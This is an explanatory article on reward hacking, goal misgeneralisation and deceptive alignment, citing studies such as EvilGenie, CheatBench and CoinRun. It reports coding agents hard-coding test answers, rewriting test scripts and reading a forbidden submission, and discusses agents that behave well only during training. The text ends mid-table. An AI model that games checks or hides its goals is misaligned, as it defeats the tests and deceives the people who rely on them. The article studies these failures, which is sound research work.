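# Apparent and faithful task completion in AI agents, and how capability affects the gap between them

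## What does it mean to appear to complete a task without completing it?

An AI agent is a program, now usually built around a large language model, that works through a task in many steps. It reads files, runs commands, and writes code or text, using the results to choose its next step. People give agents work they would rather not check line by line, so they rely on automatic tests, a scoring formula, a second model acting as judge, or a person who looks over the result. These checks almost always cover less than the full task, so an agent can pass them without completing it. Researchers call this reward hacking, specification gaming, reward gaming or, in several recent studies, cheating. They were collecting examples long before language models could write working programs.

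### A function that sorts three lists

In an invented example, a programmer asks an agent for a function that takes any list of numbers and returns it in ascending order. The working folder contains three tests, which the agent can read. They check that [3, 1, 2] comes back as [1, 2, 3], [5, 4] as [4, 5], and [9, 7, 8] as [7, 8, 9]. The agent writes a function with one line for each of these lists, which returns its sorted form, and a final line that returns an empty list for anything else. The agent runs the tests, and all three pass. The programmer then tries twenty other lists, and the function fails on every one.

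The *evaluator* is whatever judges the work, in this case the test suite. The *proxy* is the measurable stand-in for what the programmer wanted, in this case the share of the three tests that the function passes. *Apparent completion* means that the evaluator accepts the work, whether or not the agent did the task as intended. *Faithful completion* means that the agent does what the person who set the task intended, and the programmer intended a function that sorts any list. The *gap* measures the distance between them:

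gap = score on the proxy − score on a better measure of the intended objective

The gap is 100 percentage points (100% − 0%) for the hard-coded function and zero for a function that really sorts. The twenty further lists are *held-out tests*, tests of the same task that the agent never sees. They show whether the function does what the programmer intended better than the three visible tests do, but they are still a sample, so a function could pass all twenty and fail on another list.

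Real models have written code that passes the visible tests without doing the task. *Countdown-Code* (2026), a study of how reward hacking arises in training, reports that one trained model, asked for a function called sum_squares, wrote one that returned 6 for the list [1, 2, 3], 14 for the list [1, 4, 9], and 0 for everything else. Those two lists were the visible tests. A second model, asked for the largest number that divides *n* and is smaller than *n*, wrote code that always returned 1, with a comment saying that it was overriding the implementation to make the test pass. The tests used only 3 and 7, which are prime, so 1 was correct both times. The Qwen Team, which develops the Qwen language models, calls this general pattern "visible-test overfitting" in *The Verification Horizon* (2026). The term means code specialised to the sample inputs, expected strings or file names that the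 agent can see.

### How agents are trained and checked

In reinforcement learning, an agent attempts a task and receives a score, called the reward. Training then adjusts the model to make whatever led to a high score more likely. The designer's intention affects this process only through the score. For programming and mathematics, developers now often use *reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards*, in which an automatic check, such as a set of unit tests, supplies the reward. If the three visible lists were such a check, the hard-coded function would earn the same reward as a correct one, and training would reinforce either.

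The *harness* is the software around the model that gives it tools, memory and instructions. It determines what the agent can access. If the agent cannot open the test file, for example, it cannot copy answers from it.

*EvilGenie* (Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld, 2025) gave an agent programming problems that it could either solve or only appear to solve. For each of 154 hard problems from LiveCodeBench, the agent received a folder containing the problem statement, a solution template, a file of test cases and a script that runs them. The agent could read, edit and run all four files, so it could solve the problem, copy the expected answers into its solution, or rewrite the script. The researchers also held back 30% of the test cases, up to ten per problem, without telling the agent. They treated a solution as suspect if it passed every visible test but failed a held-out one.

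This detector made errors in both directions. A few legitimate solutions failed one held-out test because they ran too slowly or missed an unusual input. In three other cases, Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, passed every visible and held-out test with a rule of thumb that did not solve the general problem but happened to fit a badly spread set of test cases. A gap of zero between visible and held-out results is therefore weak evidence of a real solution when the held-out tests are poor.

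### The boat and the claw

The evaluator can also be a game's score. OpenAI used reinforcement learning to train an agent on CoastRunners, a boat-racing game that gives points for hitting targets along the course but none for progress around it. The researchers had assumed that the score would reflect how well the agent raced. *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (OpenAI, 2016) reports that the boat instead circled in an isolated lagoon, hitting the same three targets each time they reappeared. Although it caught fire, hit other boats and went the wrong way, it scored on average 20 percent more than human players.

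One remedy is to replace the formula with human judgment. OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017), on work done with DeepMind, describes a system that showed people pairs of short video clips and asked which came closer to the goal. It fitted a reward function to their answers and trained the agent on that. In one task, a simulated robot was supposed to grasp an object. It learned instead to hold its claw between the camera and the object, so that it appeared to the judges to be grasping it. The reward depended on how the scene looked from one angle. The researchers fixed this particular case by adding thick white lines to the picture, which made depth easier to judge.

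By 2020 a group at DeepMind had gathered around 60 cases of this sort. In *Specification gaming*, Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues (2020) defined the behaviour as satisfying "the literal specification of an objective without achieving the intended outcome", and attributed it to the specification rather than the learning algorithm. That seems right for the boat, which had only a score to go by. But a language-model agent reads the request in ordinary words, so it makes sense to ask whether it could tell that what it did was not what the person meant.

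### Mistake, ambiguity or shortcut

Incorrect work can pass its check for quite different reasons. One is an honest mistake that the tests miss. In the sorting task, the agent might write a real sorting function with a bug that drops repeated numbers, so that [4, 2, 4] comes back as [2, 4]. None of the three visible lists contains a repeat, so the function passes all three. If eight of the twenty unseen lists contain repeats, it passes only the other twelve. Its pass rate is then 100% on the visible lists and 60% on the unseen ones, a gap of 40 points.

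An ambiguous request can lead to the same code as before, and the same gap. For example, the programmer might ask for "the numbers in this list, in order", and the agent might take this to mean each number once.

The three hard-coded answers, by contrast, are a shortcut that the agent could tell was unintended. The request covered *any* list, so no competent reader could think the programmer wanted a table of three answers.

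The runs that Gabor and colleagues collected in 2025 from three commercial coding agents contain all of these. Only four of the 435 runs on clearly specified problems produced legitimate solutions that passed the visible tests but failed a held-out one. Nine of the 154 problems were ambiguous, because either the tests accepted only one of several valid answers or some test cases broke the problem's own rules. For at least one of them, the accepted answer was arbitrary, so an agent could hardly pass without copying it. On these nine problems, OpenAI's Codex hard-coded answers four times, Claude Code three times and Google's Gemini CLI twice. On the 145 clear problems, the counts were one, three and zero respectively. Nine problems is a small sample, but the difference in rate is large. It is also not obvious what a conscientious programmer would have done with tests that contradict the instructions.

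A prompt's wording alone can change how often an agent is counted as cheating. In *CheatBench*, a set of tasks with planted opportunities to cheat, Phan, Yang and colleagues (2026) reran another researcher's chess test in which the agent can access a chess engine. The original prompt described the test as measuring the ability to beat "current best-in-class chess algorithms", which no language model can do by its own play. They changed only that sentence, so that it referred to "chess ability with other players". OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra consulted the engine in 90% of twenty games with the original wording and 15% of twenty games with the new wording. Confusion about what help was allowed may well explain much of the original rate, but the remaining 15% is harder to attribute to the original sentence.

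Some work falls between these categories. Gabor and colleagues distinguish "heuristic solutions", such as a program that solves small inputs correctly but returns a fixed guess for large ones. They count this as misaligned behaviour but not as reward hacking, because it might be the best an agent can do with a problem it cannot solve. How to classify such a solution seems to depend largely on whether the agent mentions the guess.

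Explaining the failure as a mistake requires a claim about the agent's competence and what the tests cover, and explaining it as ambiguity requires a claim about the instruction. Neither requires a claim about the agent's aims. Even a blatant shortcut does not establish an aim by itself. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (2018) describes how researchers at MIT Lincoln Labs tried GenProg, a program that repairs faulty software by mutating it and keeping the versions that pass the most tests, on a faulty sorting program. The tests checked whether the output was in order. GenProg made the sorting program return an empty list every time, which passed because an empty list contains nothing out of order. The result closely resembles the work of the invented agent above, but mutation and selection produced it without any understanding of the task.

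Claiming that an agent could tell a shortcut was unintended requires evidence that was available to the agent: the words of the request, a stated rule, or its own reasoning. In one CheatBench run, after a checker had rejected seven of its protein designs, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 wrote that it should not look at a colleague's submitted designs, then opened them with its next command. This supports a claim about that particular choice, but does not by itself show that the agent pursues high scores as a goal across situations (reward seeking). It also does not show goal misgeneralisation, in which an agent trained on a correct reward learns a different goal that happened to fit its training.

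### Two definitions of cheating

Studies that count cheating have to define it, and two of the main ones define it differently. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, uses computer-security exercises in which the model must break into a simulated system and find a hidden string. Because breaking in is the assignment, the definition has to separate permitted targets from forbidden ones. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* defines cheating as an action "out of scope for the task or explicitly disallowed by the rules", taken to reach a goal by a route that the task should not permit. AISI adds that the label need not imply deceptive intent, and that some cases may be genuine misunderstandings.

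Phan and colleagues count it as cheating when an agent violates the expectation of honest work that an assignment creates, even if that expectation is unwritten. In their writing task, an interviewer will judge the agent's ability, and log files lead to another candidate's submission. The prompt does not forbid reading the submission, but an agent that reads it has cheated, while one that only comes across the path has not. The judgment depends on context, since consulting an existing proof may be acceptable when a mathematician wants a result but cheating in an interview. Phan and colleagues deliberately avoid explicit prohibitions because a written ban would turn the exercise into a test of obedience and hint that someone is watching for violations.

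AISI's definition is easier to apply because a reviewer can compare an action with a stated scope, though it may miss misconduct that no rule-writer foresaw. The CheatBench definition covers such cases, but it relies on a judgement about common sense that people may dispute. The hard-coded sorting function would presumably count as cheating under both, but cheating rates under the two definitions are not comparable.

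Neither rate measures the gap, because both studies include failed attempts, which may leave no false appearance of success. In *EvilGenie*, Claude Code hard-coded a few answers and still failed some of the visible tests. Gemini CLI altered the test script although its solution was correct by the original script, so there was reward hacking but no gap. A gap can also occur without reward hacking, as with the function that drops repeated numbers.

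### Capability, propensity, exposure

*Capability* is what an agent can do when it tries, judged on a stated measure such as the share of hard programming problems it solves. *Propensity* is how often it takes an unintended route when one is available. *Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (2026) argues for measuring the two separately because some failures come from behavioural tendencies rather than a lack of ability. Its follow-up, *A Battery for AI Propensity Measurement* (2026), extends the method beyond the first set of traits, which included risk aversion and introversion. *Exposure* is how often an agent discovers that an unintended route exists. In CheatBench, this means finding the planted clue, whether or not the agent then acts on it.

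Exposure and propensity multiply. If propensity covers only the runs in which the agent has found the route, then

share of runs in which the agent takes the route = exposure × propensity

A weak agent might find a shortcut in 20 of 100 runs and use it in 10. It cheats in 10% of runs, and its propensity to use the shortcut once found is 50%. A stronger agent might find the shortcut in 80 of 100 runs and use it in 20. It cheats in 20% of runs, but its propensity is 25%. The stronger agent cheats more often because it is better at finding the shortcut, even though it is less inclined to use it. Someone who saw only the final rates would wrongly conclude that it was more inclined to cheat.

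The broad worry that capable agents are better at seeming to succeed therefore breaks up into separate claims, which need separate evidence:

1. More capable agents have more ways to appear successful. To test this, one asks whether they find and can carry out routes that weaker agents miss on the same tasks.
2. More capable agents use such routes more often. This is a claim about rates on matched tasks, and it could fail even if the first holds, because an agent that can do the work honestly has less need of a shortcut, and because training can discourage shortcuts.
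3. When more capable agents do use them, the results are harder to detect or more harmful. Here the evidence has to come from what evaluators miss and from the damage done, and a count of attempts says little about either.

In *The State of Reward Hacking in AI*, an overview from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, Rogero (2026) finds that more capable models hack in more sophisticated ways, but that results are mixed on whether they do it more often. AISI points out that the consequences could grow even if the rate of cheating stays the same.

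## Is this reward hacking, goal misgeneralisation or something else?

The boat in CoastRunners circled its lagoon because circling earned points, so the fault was in the score. An agent can also learn the wrong goal from a reward that was correct throughout training, which researchers call goal misgeneralisation. It can look exactly like reward hacking from outside, but correcting the reward would not prevent it.

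Koch, Langosco and colleagues (2021), in *Objective Robustness in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, gave what they believed were the first experimental demonstrations of goal misgeneralisation. They called it an "objective robustness" failure, and later retitled the paper *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*. In such a failure, an agent in a situation that differs from training still acts capably but earns little reward, because it now appears to optimise a different objective. They say that an agent has an objective if describing it as pursuing that objective helps to predict its behaviour, even if the network contains no explicit representation of the goal.

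A DeepMind paper, *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), defines the failure in much the same way, as a learned program competently pursuing an undesired goal even though the designer's specification was correct. A summary of that work, *How undesired goals can arise with correct rewards* (Shah, Krakovna and colleagues, 2022), describes a system whose capabilities carry over to new situations but whose goal does not do so as desired. Both definitions require competence, so they exclude a robot that falls over on an unfamiliar floor because it has failed to generalise a skill.

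### The coin at the end of the level

The standard example comes from CoinRun, a platform game built to measure how well agents cope with levels they have never seen. *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2018) describes levels in which the agent starts at the far left and a single coin lies at the far right, with fixed and moving obstacles in between. A level ends when the agent hits an obstacle, collects the coin or runs out of time after 1,000 steps. The agent is rewarded only for collecting the coin.

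Koch and colleagues trained an agent on 100,000 of these levels for 200 million time steps, then tested it on levels where the coin was in a random but reachable place. The agent sometimes ran into the coin by accident, but otherwise it generally ignored the coin and continued to the right-hand end of the level. *coinrun videos*, a page of recordings, shows such an agent still dodging monsters and obstacles on the way, then waiting at the end until the level times out with zero reward.

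In every training level, collecting the coin and reaching the right-hand end required the same actions and earned the same reward, so the training data gave the agent no reason to learn one goal over the other. Koch and colleagues suspect that the learning algorithm favoured the end of the level because "move right" is a simpler rule for choosing actions. They acknowledge that expecting an agent to single out the coin under these conditions may seem unreasonable, but they respond that this ambiguity is the problem they are studying and that more realistic tasks are likely to contain it too.

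Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023) repeated the experiment in *CoinRun*, and their agent collected the moved coin in 59.13% of 50,000 test levels. To check whether the agent was at least partly seeking the coin, they ran a simple program that chose at random between moving right, jumping right and moving down and to the right. The program collected the coin in 55.50% of levels. Armstrong and colleagues think the trained agent's advantage of only 3.63 percentage points could come entirely from its skill at avoiding monsters, lava and dead ends. In one level, the trained agent jumped against the right-hand wall indefinitely with the coin in view behind it.

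They also tested a remedy, a proprietary method from Aligned AI, the company where some of them worked. The agent explored 50 levels with moved coins, without reward, and produced two candidate goals that fitted its original training. A person then chose between two pictures, one for each goal. After further training on the chosen goal, the agent collected the coin in 71.70% of levels. These are the company's own results, but they suggest that the standard agent failed in large part because it lacked information about which goal its designers had meant. The retrained agent still missed the coin in more than a quarter of levels, so a missed coin does not always indicate a wrong goal.

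An easier remedy is to vary the training levels. Koch and colleagues trained a series of agents with the coin in a random place in 0, 2, 3, 6 or 11% of levels. As that share rose, the agents skipped the coin and ran to the end less often. A commenter on *Empirical Observations of Objective Robustness Failures* (jbkjr and Langosco, 2021), a forum post about the work, read its chart as showing that 2% was enough to cut this failure to a third. The commenter also noticed that agents died or got stuck more often, and wondered whether they had learned that running right was not enough before they were skilled enough to do better. One recorded agent, trained with coins placed anywhere in the rightmost fifth of the level, learned to collect coins wherever they were, so the training did not have to cover every position.

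The wrong goal an agent learns can also be a step towards the right one. In another of Koch and colleagues' games, the agent earned a reward for each chest it opened, and each chest used up a key. Training levels had twice as many chests as keys, so every key was useful. In test levels with twice as many keys as chests, the agent still went out of its way to collect all the keys before opening the last chest, although half of them were useless. Passing tests is a similar step for a coding agent. It usually goes with finishing the job, but is of little use to a programmer on its own.

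### How to tell them apart

Koch and colleagues separate the two failures by applying the training reward to the unwanted behaviour. The behaviour scores well if it is reward hacking and badly if it is goal misgeneralisation, because a misgeneralising agent is pursuing something that the reward did not measure. The boat was reward hacking because it outscored human players, whereas the CoinRun agent scored nothing when it went to the wall. The table groups the possibilities by what was true in training.

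| | The agent learned the intended goal | The agent learned a different goal |
|---|---|---|
| The reward was correct | Faithful completion, apart from honest mistakes | Goal misgeneralisation: the CoinRun agent runs past the coin |
| The reward was flawed | Faithful completion despite the flaw: the agent writes a real sorting function although three hard-coded answers would have passed | Reward hacking: the boat circles for points |

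The bottom right cell needs care because a system such as the program-repair tool GenProg can hack its reward without having a goal in any rich sense. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) points out that the two failures can also occur together. For instance, a boat agent trained on points might learn to chase anything that looks like a target, and keep doing so on a course where targets are worth nothing. Points would be a poor measure of racing, and the agent would have learned to pursue targets instead of points.

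A low score can also come from incompetence. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) describes a check for this in reinforcement-learning agents, which compares levels where the proxy goal and the true goal call for different behaviour with levels where they do not. If an agent does well where the goals agree, and scores well on the proxy where they differ, a wrong goal explains its failure better than a lack of skill does. In a version of the keys-and-chests game, the levels that separated the goals had at most three reachable chests, so an agent carrying more than three keys was probably putting too much weight on keys. The results suggested the failing agents had kept enough skill to pursue the proxy.

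### Sound tests in training, then a faulty one

The label is harder to apply when the agent's learned goal is to satisfy the evaluator. Suppose developers train a coding agent by rewarding it for passing automatic tests, and only correct code passes them. The agent learns to make the visible tests pass. A programmer then asks it for a sorting function and supplies a test with a typo, which expects [3, 1, 2] to be sorted as [1, 3, 2]. A correct function would fail this test, so the agent writes one and adds a line that returns [1, 3, 2] for that list. The code then passes every test.

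It seems clearest to say that the agent's goal misgeneralised in training, and that the agent then exploited a flawed proxy on the programmer's task. The first part looks like goal misgeneralisation because passing the tests and doing the task earned the same reward throughout training, just as reaching the coin and reaching the end of the level did, and the difference appeared only when conditions changed. Whether the new behaviour would earn the training reward, as in reward hacking, depends on how one describes that reward. If the reward was for passing the tests, the code with the special line would earn it in full. If it was for correct code, which the sound tests measured accurately, the same code would score badly. Both descriptions fit every training example.

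The diagnosis depends on how the agent was trained. Suppose 10 of 1,000 training tasks had faulty tests, and the agent earned one point for each task whose tests it passed. An agent that always made the tests pass would earn 1,000 points, and one that always wrote correct code would earn 990. Training would then have favoured special lines of this kind, so the agent would be repeating a reward hack it had learned. If the developers had spotted the ten faulty tests and rewarded correct code on those tasks, the totals would be reversed. The CoinRun results give some reason to think that even 1 or 2% of such cases could affect what an agent learns. But they come from small networks trained from scratch on a game, and a large language model might respond differently.

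The same special line in the same file could be either failure, and telling which requires knowing what the training rewarded. Someone who only uses the agent will rarely know this. All three commercial agents that Gabor and colleagues studied hard-coded answers to some of the problems with unsound tests, but we cannot tell from those runs alone whether the agents had earned rewards for similar behaviour before. A faithful agent would presumably write the correct function and point out that the test contradicts the request.

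A broader version of the same mistake is to learn that reward itself is the goal. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* suggests that reward tampering, in which an agent interferes with the mechanism that produces its reward, can be seen as a kind of goal misgeneralisation. An agent that aimed at reward would do the task as long as that was the only way to get it, but would alter the reward directly once it could. Experiments are needed to find out whether training produces such agents.

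### Good behaviour as a strategy

*Goal Misgeneralization* also compares two hypothetical future systems. One tries to do what its designers intend. The other has a different goal, but is capable enough to know that its designers would penalise it for acting on that goal, so it behaves well during training. This is called *deceptive alignment*, in which an agent with a different goal performs well to prevent training from changing that goal. Because the two systems behave identically in training, training would not favour the first even if the reward were correct on every occasion.

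The CoinRun agent collected coins in training because they lay on its route, and it did not need to know that it was being trained. A deceptive agent, by contrast, would need a goal that extends beyond training, an understanding that training alters agents that score badly, and a way to tell when it is being trained. Such an agent could arise under a correct or a flawed reward, since it would do whatever earned a high score in either case. If the reward is correct, its behaviour counts as a special case of goal misgeneralisation.

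All of these agents can produce the same passing result. An agent may pass a set of tests because it took a shortcut that the tests miss, because its misgeneralised goal happens to call for correct code on this task, or because passing keeps training from changing it. Or it may simply have done the work as intended. The effect of a pass on the odds between two of these explanations is

odds after the pass = odds before the pass × P(pass if faithful) / P(pass if deceptive)

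If someone initially thinks an agent is nine times as likely to be faithful as deceptive, and both kinds of agent would certainly pass a test, then a pass leaves the odds at 9 × 1/1 = 9. A thousand more passes of the same sort would not change them. Passing shows that the agent is competent, but both explanations already assume that.

*The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) formalises this point. It considers goals that lead to the same behaviour in the training environment but different behaviour elsewhere, and proves that training an agent in such an environment may result in goal misgeneralisation. The proof does not show how often this happens.

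Each explanation calls for different evidence. Held-out tests can expose a shortcut, and changed conditions, such as a moved coin or a faulty test, can expose a misgeneralised goal. Neither reliably exposes a deceptive agent, because it would pass any test it recognised as one. Researchers might instead look inside the network, but this is difficult even in CoinRun. jbkjr and Langosco examined the agent's estimate of how much reward lay ahead. In the run they tracked, the estimate rose far more as the agent approached the right-hand wall than in response to the coin. That fits the agent's behaviour, but they called their attempt to identify what the network had learned about coins "somewhat inconclusive".

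### Does this happen in language models?

*Goal Misgeneralization* includes an early example with Gopher, a DeepMind language model. The researchers gave Gopher ten worked examples of evaluating expressions with two unknowns, such as x + y − 3, in which the model first asks the user for their values. Given an expression with no unknowns, Gopher still asked a question, such as "What's 6?", before answering. The examples were all correct, but they fitted "always ask something first" as well as "ask for what you need". Gopher was only prompted, with no reward or further training, so the case shows that such ambiguity can mislead a language model but provides little evidence about reinforcement learning.

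Other attempts gave less clear results. *more examples of goal misgeneralization*, a forum post on the same research, describes a test of whether a model that summarised news articles had learned to state real-world facts for their own sake. The researchers gave it essays that contained no such facts. The model sometimes made facts up, but its behaviour seemed generally odd, and they could not describe it as competently pursuing a wrong goal. Koch and colleagues could tell what the CoinRun agent was heading for because it kept going there, but a language model in an unfamiliar situation can behave strangely in ways that don't suggest any simple goal.

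A more recent experiment, in *Measuring Reward Hacking and Reasoning-Answer Decoupling Under Position-Confounded Optimization* (2026), is closer to CoinRun. In one set of training data, the correct answer to every multiple-choice question was option A. The models learned to choose answers by position, and their behaviour also shifted on data outside the training set. The title uses the term reward hacking, but the paper also presents the result as a language-model instance of goal misgeneralisation. By the test above, goal misgeneralisation is the better label, because A really was the correct answer each time. The demonstration is weaker than CoinRun in one respect. Always choosing A takes no skill, so it cannot by itself show that the model remained competent, as dodging monsters on the way to the wrong place does for the CoinRun agent.

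Most of the direct evidence still comes from smaller agents in simple environments. *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning* (2026) trained agents in more than 100 ways and tested each on over 250 unfamiliar environments, to see whether training predicts which goal an agent will pursue later. It notes that researchers know comparatively little about how a sequence of training stages shapes that goal. This matters for language models because developers also train them in stages, often with different rewards.

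### What capability does in each case

A more capable agent pursues a misgeneralised goal more effectively. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) explains this with an agent that plans using two learned models, one that predicts what each action will lead to and one that scores the outcomes. Poor predictions make the agent blunder, and improving them helps. But if the scoring is systematically wrong, better predictions let the agent plan more competently towards the wrong outcome. A CoinRun agent that got better at jumping and dodging would reach the wall more reliably but be no more likely to turn back for the coin. Koch and colleagues similarly argue that an incompetent agent causes accidents, while one that capably pursues a wrong objective becomes more dangerous as its capability grows.

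Greater capability could make an agent more or less likely to learn a wrong goal. Koch and colleagues expect agents to learn a proxy more readily when it is simpler than the true reward, easier to predict, or gives more frequent feedback. They also suggest, as a hypothesis for later work to test, that a larger model may be less prone to this when the true reward is hard to predict, because it can represent that reward better. Capable agents also tend to need varied training, which can help separate the goal of reaching the coin from that of reaching the end of the level. But people are likely to give more capable agents a wider range of work, which creates more situations where pursuing a proxy doesn't achieve the true goal.

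A better understanding of the world does not guarantee that an agent has the right goal. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* cites a theorem by Richens and Everitt, which shows that an agent that is robustly capable in an environment must have learned how causes and effects work there. The theorem takes the agent's goal as given, so it does not show whether training produced the right one. Similarly, understanding an instruction may not determine whether a model follows it. A capable language model can probably work out that the programmer's test contains a typing error, which gives it one less excuse for writing the special line, but it might still write it.

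Reward hacking does not require general competence, as GenProg's empty lists show, though a more capable agent may find ways to exploit the reward that a weaker one would miss. Deceptive alignment requires the most capability, because an agent that cannot tell training from ordinary use cannot deliberately behave well in one and differently in the other. Greater capability could therefore make deceptive alignment possible and harder to detect, but this would not show that training gives agents the kind of goal that would lead them to attempt it.

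## Why might greater capability create more ways to appear successful?

An agent that can find a colleague's solution in a log file, or work out which inputs a test will use, has more ways to pass without doing the work. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016), an early research agenda for the field, argued that a workable hack becomes more likely as an agent grows more complex and has more strategies available, just as bugs become more likely as a program grows more complex.

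### The argument step by step

1. A more capable agent can carry out every plan that a weaker agent can, and some others.
2. Both agents face the same evaluator.
3. That evaluator accepts some unfaithful plans, which pass without doing the task as the person intended.
4. The more capable agent therefore has at least as many unfaithful plans that would pass.

In the sorting task, a weak agent might only be able to copy the three expected answers from the test file. A stronger agent could also rewrite the script that runs the tests, or replace the script's comparison function so that every comparison succeeds. If the evaluator accepts all three methods, the stronger agent has three ways to pass falsely instead of one. If it had gained only better sorting algorithms, it would still have one. By this argument, the number cannot fall, but it rises only if some of the new plans are unfaithful and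 also get past the evaluator.

Greater capability seems likely to give agents that operate a computer more ways to appear successful. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) sorts reward hacks into two overlapping groups. In one, the scoring rule rewards the wrong behaviour, as in the boat race. In the other, the rule may be reasonable, but glitches or missing restrictions in the environment let the agent bypass the challenge. Rewriting the test script belongs to the second group, and finding such openings takes some skill with files and programs.

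*Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation* (2026) found something like a threshold in one coding environment. Visible hacking appeared only in models above a certain size, and only once they could also predict what the evaluator would accept. The paper's measure of hacking was 0.48 for a model with 7 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network) and 0.65 for one with 14 billion. Other environments might have a different threshold or none.

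If "more capable" means "able to do more when it tries", then a stronger agent can, almost by definition, carry out every plan that a weaker agent can. But measures of capability are usually averages. A model can score higher on hard programming problems and still be worse at operating a web browser, so it may be unable to use a shortcut that the lower-scoring model can. The claim also assumes that the harness gives both models the same access.

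### Which evaluators accept unfaithful work?

The argument would not apply with a perfect evaluator, which would accept no unfaithful plans. Such an evaluator may be possible for some tasks. For example, a sorting function is correct if its output is in order and contains exactly the numbers it was given, and a programmer can sometimes prove that a function always meets both conditions. Both are necessary, because GenProg's empty lists met the first but not the second.

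Wang and Huang (2026), in *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation*, treat imperfect evaluation as an axiom. They suppose that the quality of a piece of work has N separate aspects and that the evaluator measures only K of them, where K < N. They allow that formal verification could in principle cover every aspect, but consider this unrealistic for general-purpose AI. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) argues that, for code, a fixed set of unit tests cannot cover the vast range of ways an agent might interact with its environment.

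An evaluator that wrongly accepts bad work gives an agent a false way to pass, while one that wrongly rejects good work does not. *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (2026) studied this with tasks whose rules a program could check exactly. The researchers made seven degraded versions of the exact checker, trained a small language model against each, and used the exact checker to score every answer during training. Verifiers that erred towards acceptance led to hacking. With one of them, the model earned less true reward than a model trained on the exact reward in every repetition of the experiment, and the difference was statistically significant in most. The results were worse still with a second verifier of this kind. The experiment used only 4-billion-parameter models and one training method, but it isolates the effect of wrongly accepting bad work.

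### When is a proxy hackable?

Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, gave what they call the first formal definition of reward hacking. They describe an agent's behaviour as a *policy*, a rule that gives the probability of each action in each situation. The value J of a policy is the total reward it earns on average, with later rewards usually counting for less. A proxy is *hackable*, relative to the true reward and a given set of policies, if the set contains two policies A and B for which

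J_proxy(A) > J_proxy(B) and J_true(A) < J_true(B)

Switching from B to A then raises the score but makes the real result worse. If the set contains no such pair, the proxy is *unhackable*.

Their example is a robot that cleans a house with an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, for an owner who values each clean room at one point. A proxy that counts only the attic is hackable, because cleaning just the attic scores 1 and cleaning the bedroom and kitchen scores 0, although the owner would prefer two clean rooms. A proxy that counts only the attic and bedroom is unhackable, provided the robot either cleans a room or leaves it alone. Any increase in this proxy is worth at least one point to the owner, who can lose at most one point from the kitchen, so a higher proxy score never leaves the owner worse off.

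If the robot can act with some randomness, the proxy that leaves out the kitchen becomes hackable. Neither the proxy nor the owner's wishes have changed, but the robot has more policies available. Policy A always cleans the attic and nothing else, so it scores 1 on the proxy and is worth 1 to the owner. Policy B cleans the attic nine times in ten and always cleans the kitchen, so it scores only 0.9 on the proxy but is worth 1.9 to the owner.

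### Large and small sets of policies

The paper's main theorem generalises this to any set of policies that contains an "open" subset. Roughly, this means that the agent can start from some policy in the set and change its action probabilities slightly in any direction without leaving the set. The set of all policies that involve chance is one example. On such a set, a proxy is unhackable only if it ranks all policies exactly as the true reward does, or if one of the two rewards is constant and so ranks all policies equally. The paper's abstract mentions only the constant case.

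A policy's value depends linearly on how often the policy leads to each situation and takes each action there, so each reward function has a direction of change in those frequencies that increases the value fastest. If this direction differs between the proxy and the true reward, some small step will raise one value and lower the other. If the set of available policies is open, the agent can take that step. Considering only policies that already score close to the maximum does not prevent this, because that set also contains an open subset.

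If the agent can choose only from a finite list of policies, however, and the frequencies for those policies do not all lie on a single line, there is always at least one unhackable proxy that is neither constant nor equivalent to the true reward. We can find one by gradually altering the true reward towards a reward that ranks some pair of policies the other way round. A pair has to tie before it reverses, so stopping at the first tie gives a proxy that overlooks a difference without getting any comparison backwards, much like the proxy that ignores the kitchen. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) found that the original statement of this theorem left out the condition about the line, which it considers a minor oversight.

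A proxy is hackable if the set of available policies contains even one pair that the proxy ranks in the wrong order. When greater capability adds policies to the set, it can create such a pair but cannot remove one. Suppose a weak coding agent can submit either an empty file or a function that sorts most lists and passes two of the three visible tests. The tests rank these two correctly. A stronger agent can also hard-code all three answers, which scores higher than the partial function but is worth less, so the same tests become hackable.

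The theorem does not distinguish weak agents from strong ones. Even a weak agent has an open set of policies if it can vary its action probabilities freely, so almost any imperfect proxy is hackable for it too. The definition of hackability also includes tiny losses and pairs of policies that an agent would be unlikely ever to find. Skalse and colleagues acknowledge that the definition is arguably too strict. They write that hackability is "far from a guarantee of hacking", and point out that a dishwashing robot is very unlikely to solve climate change during training, even though doing so would score badly on clean dishes and very well on human welfare.

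*Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (Laidlaw and colleagues, 2025) gives a less strict definition. It compares policies with a reference policy under which the proxy and the true reward are correlated. A proxy is hackable if the policy that maximises it earns less true reward than the reference policy. Suppose the reference is a robot that cleans each room with probability one half, which is worth 1.5 points to the owner on average. A robot that maximises the proxy for attic and bedroom earns the owner at least 2 points, so that proxy now counts as safe. If the proxy covers only the attic and the robot cleans nothing else, the owner gets 1 point and the proxy still counts as hackable. This definition seems closer to what people worry about, which is that optimising the score leaves them worse off than before.

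### Proxies that leave out some of what matters

The cleaning robot could ignore the kitchen without harming it, but the things a proxy omits often compete with the things it measures. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) models a person who cares about L attributes of the world and a robot whose proxy includes only J of them, where J < L. The robot cannot raise every attribute at once because resources are limited.

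They illustrate this with a system that recommends content. Its designers care about advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being, and true utility is the sum of the four. The example represents limited attention and screen space by capping the sum of the squares of the four values at 100. The proxy includes only revenue and engagement. The starting values in the table are invented, but they follow these rules.

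| | Revenue | Engagement | Diversity | Well-being | Proxy | True utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 | 1 | 7 | 7 | 2 | 16 |
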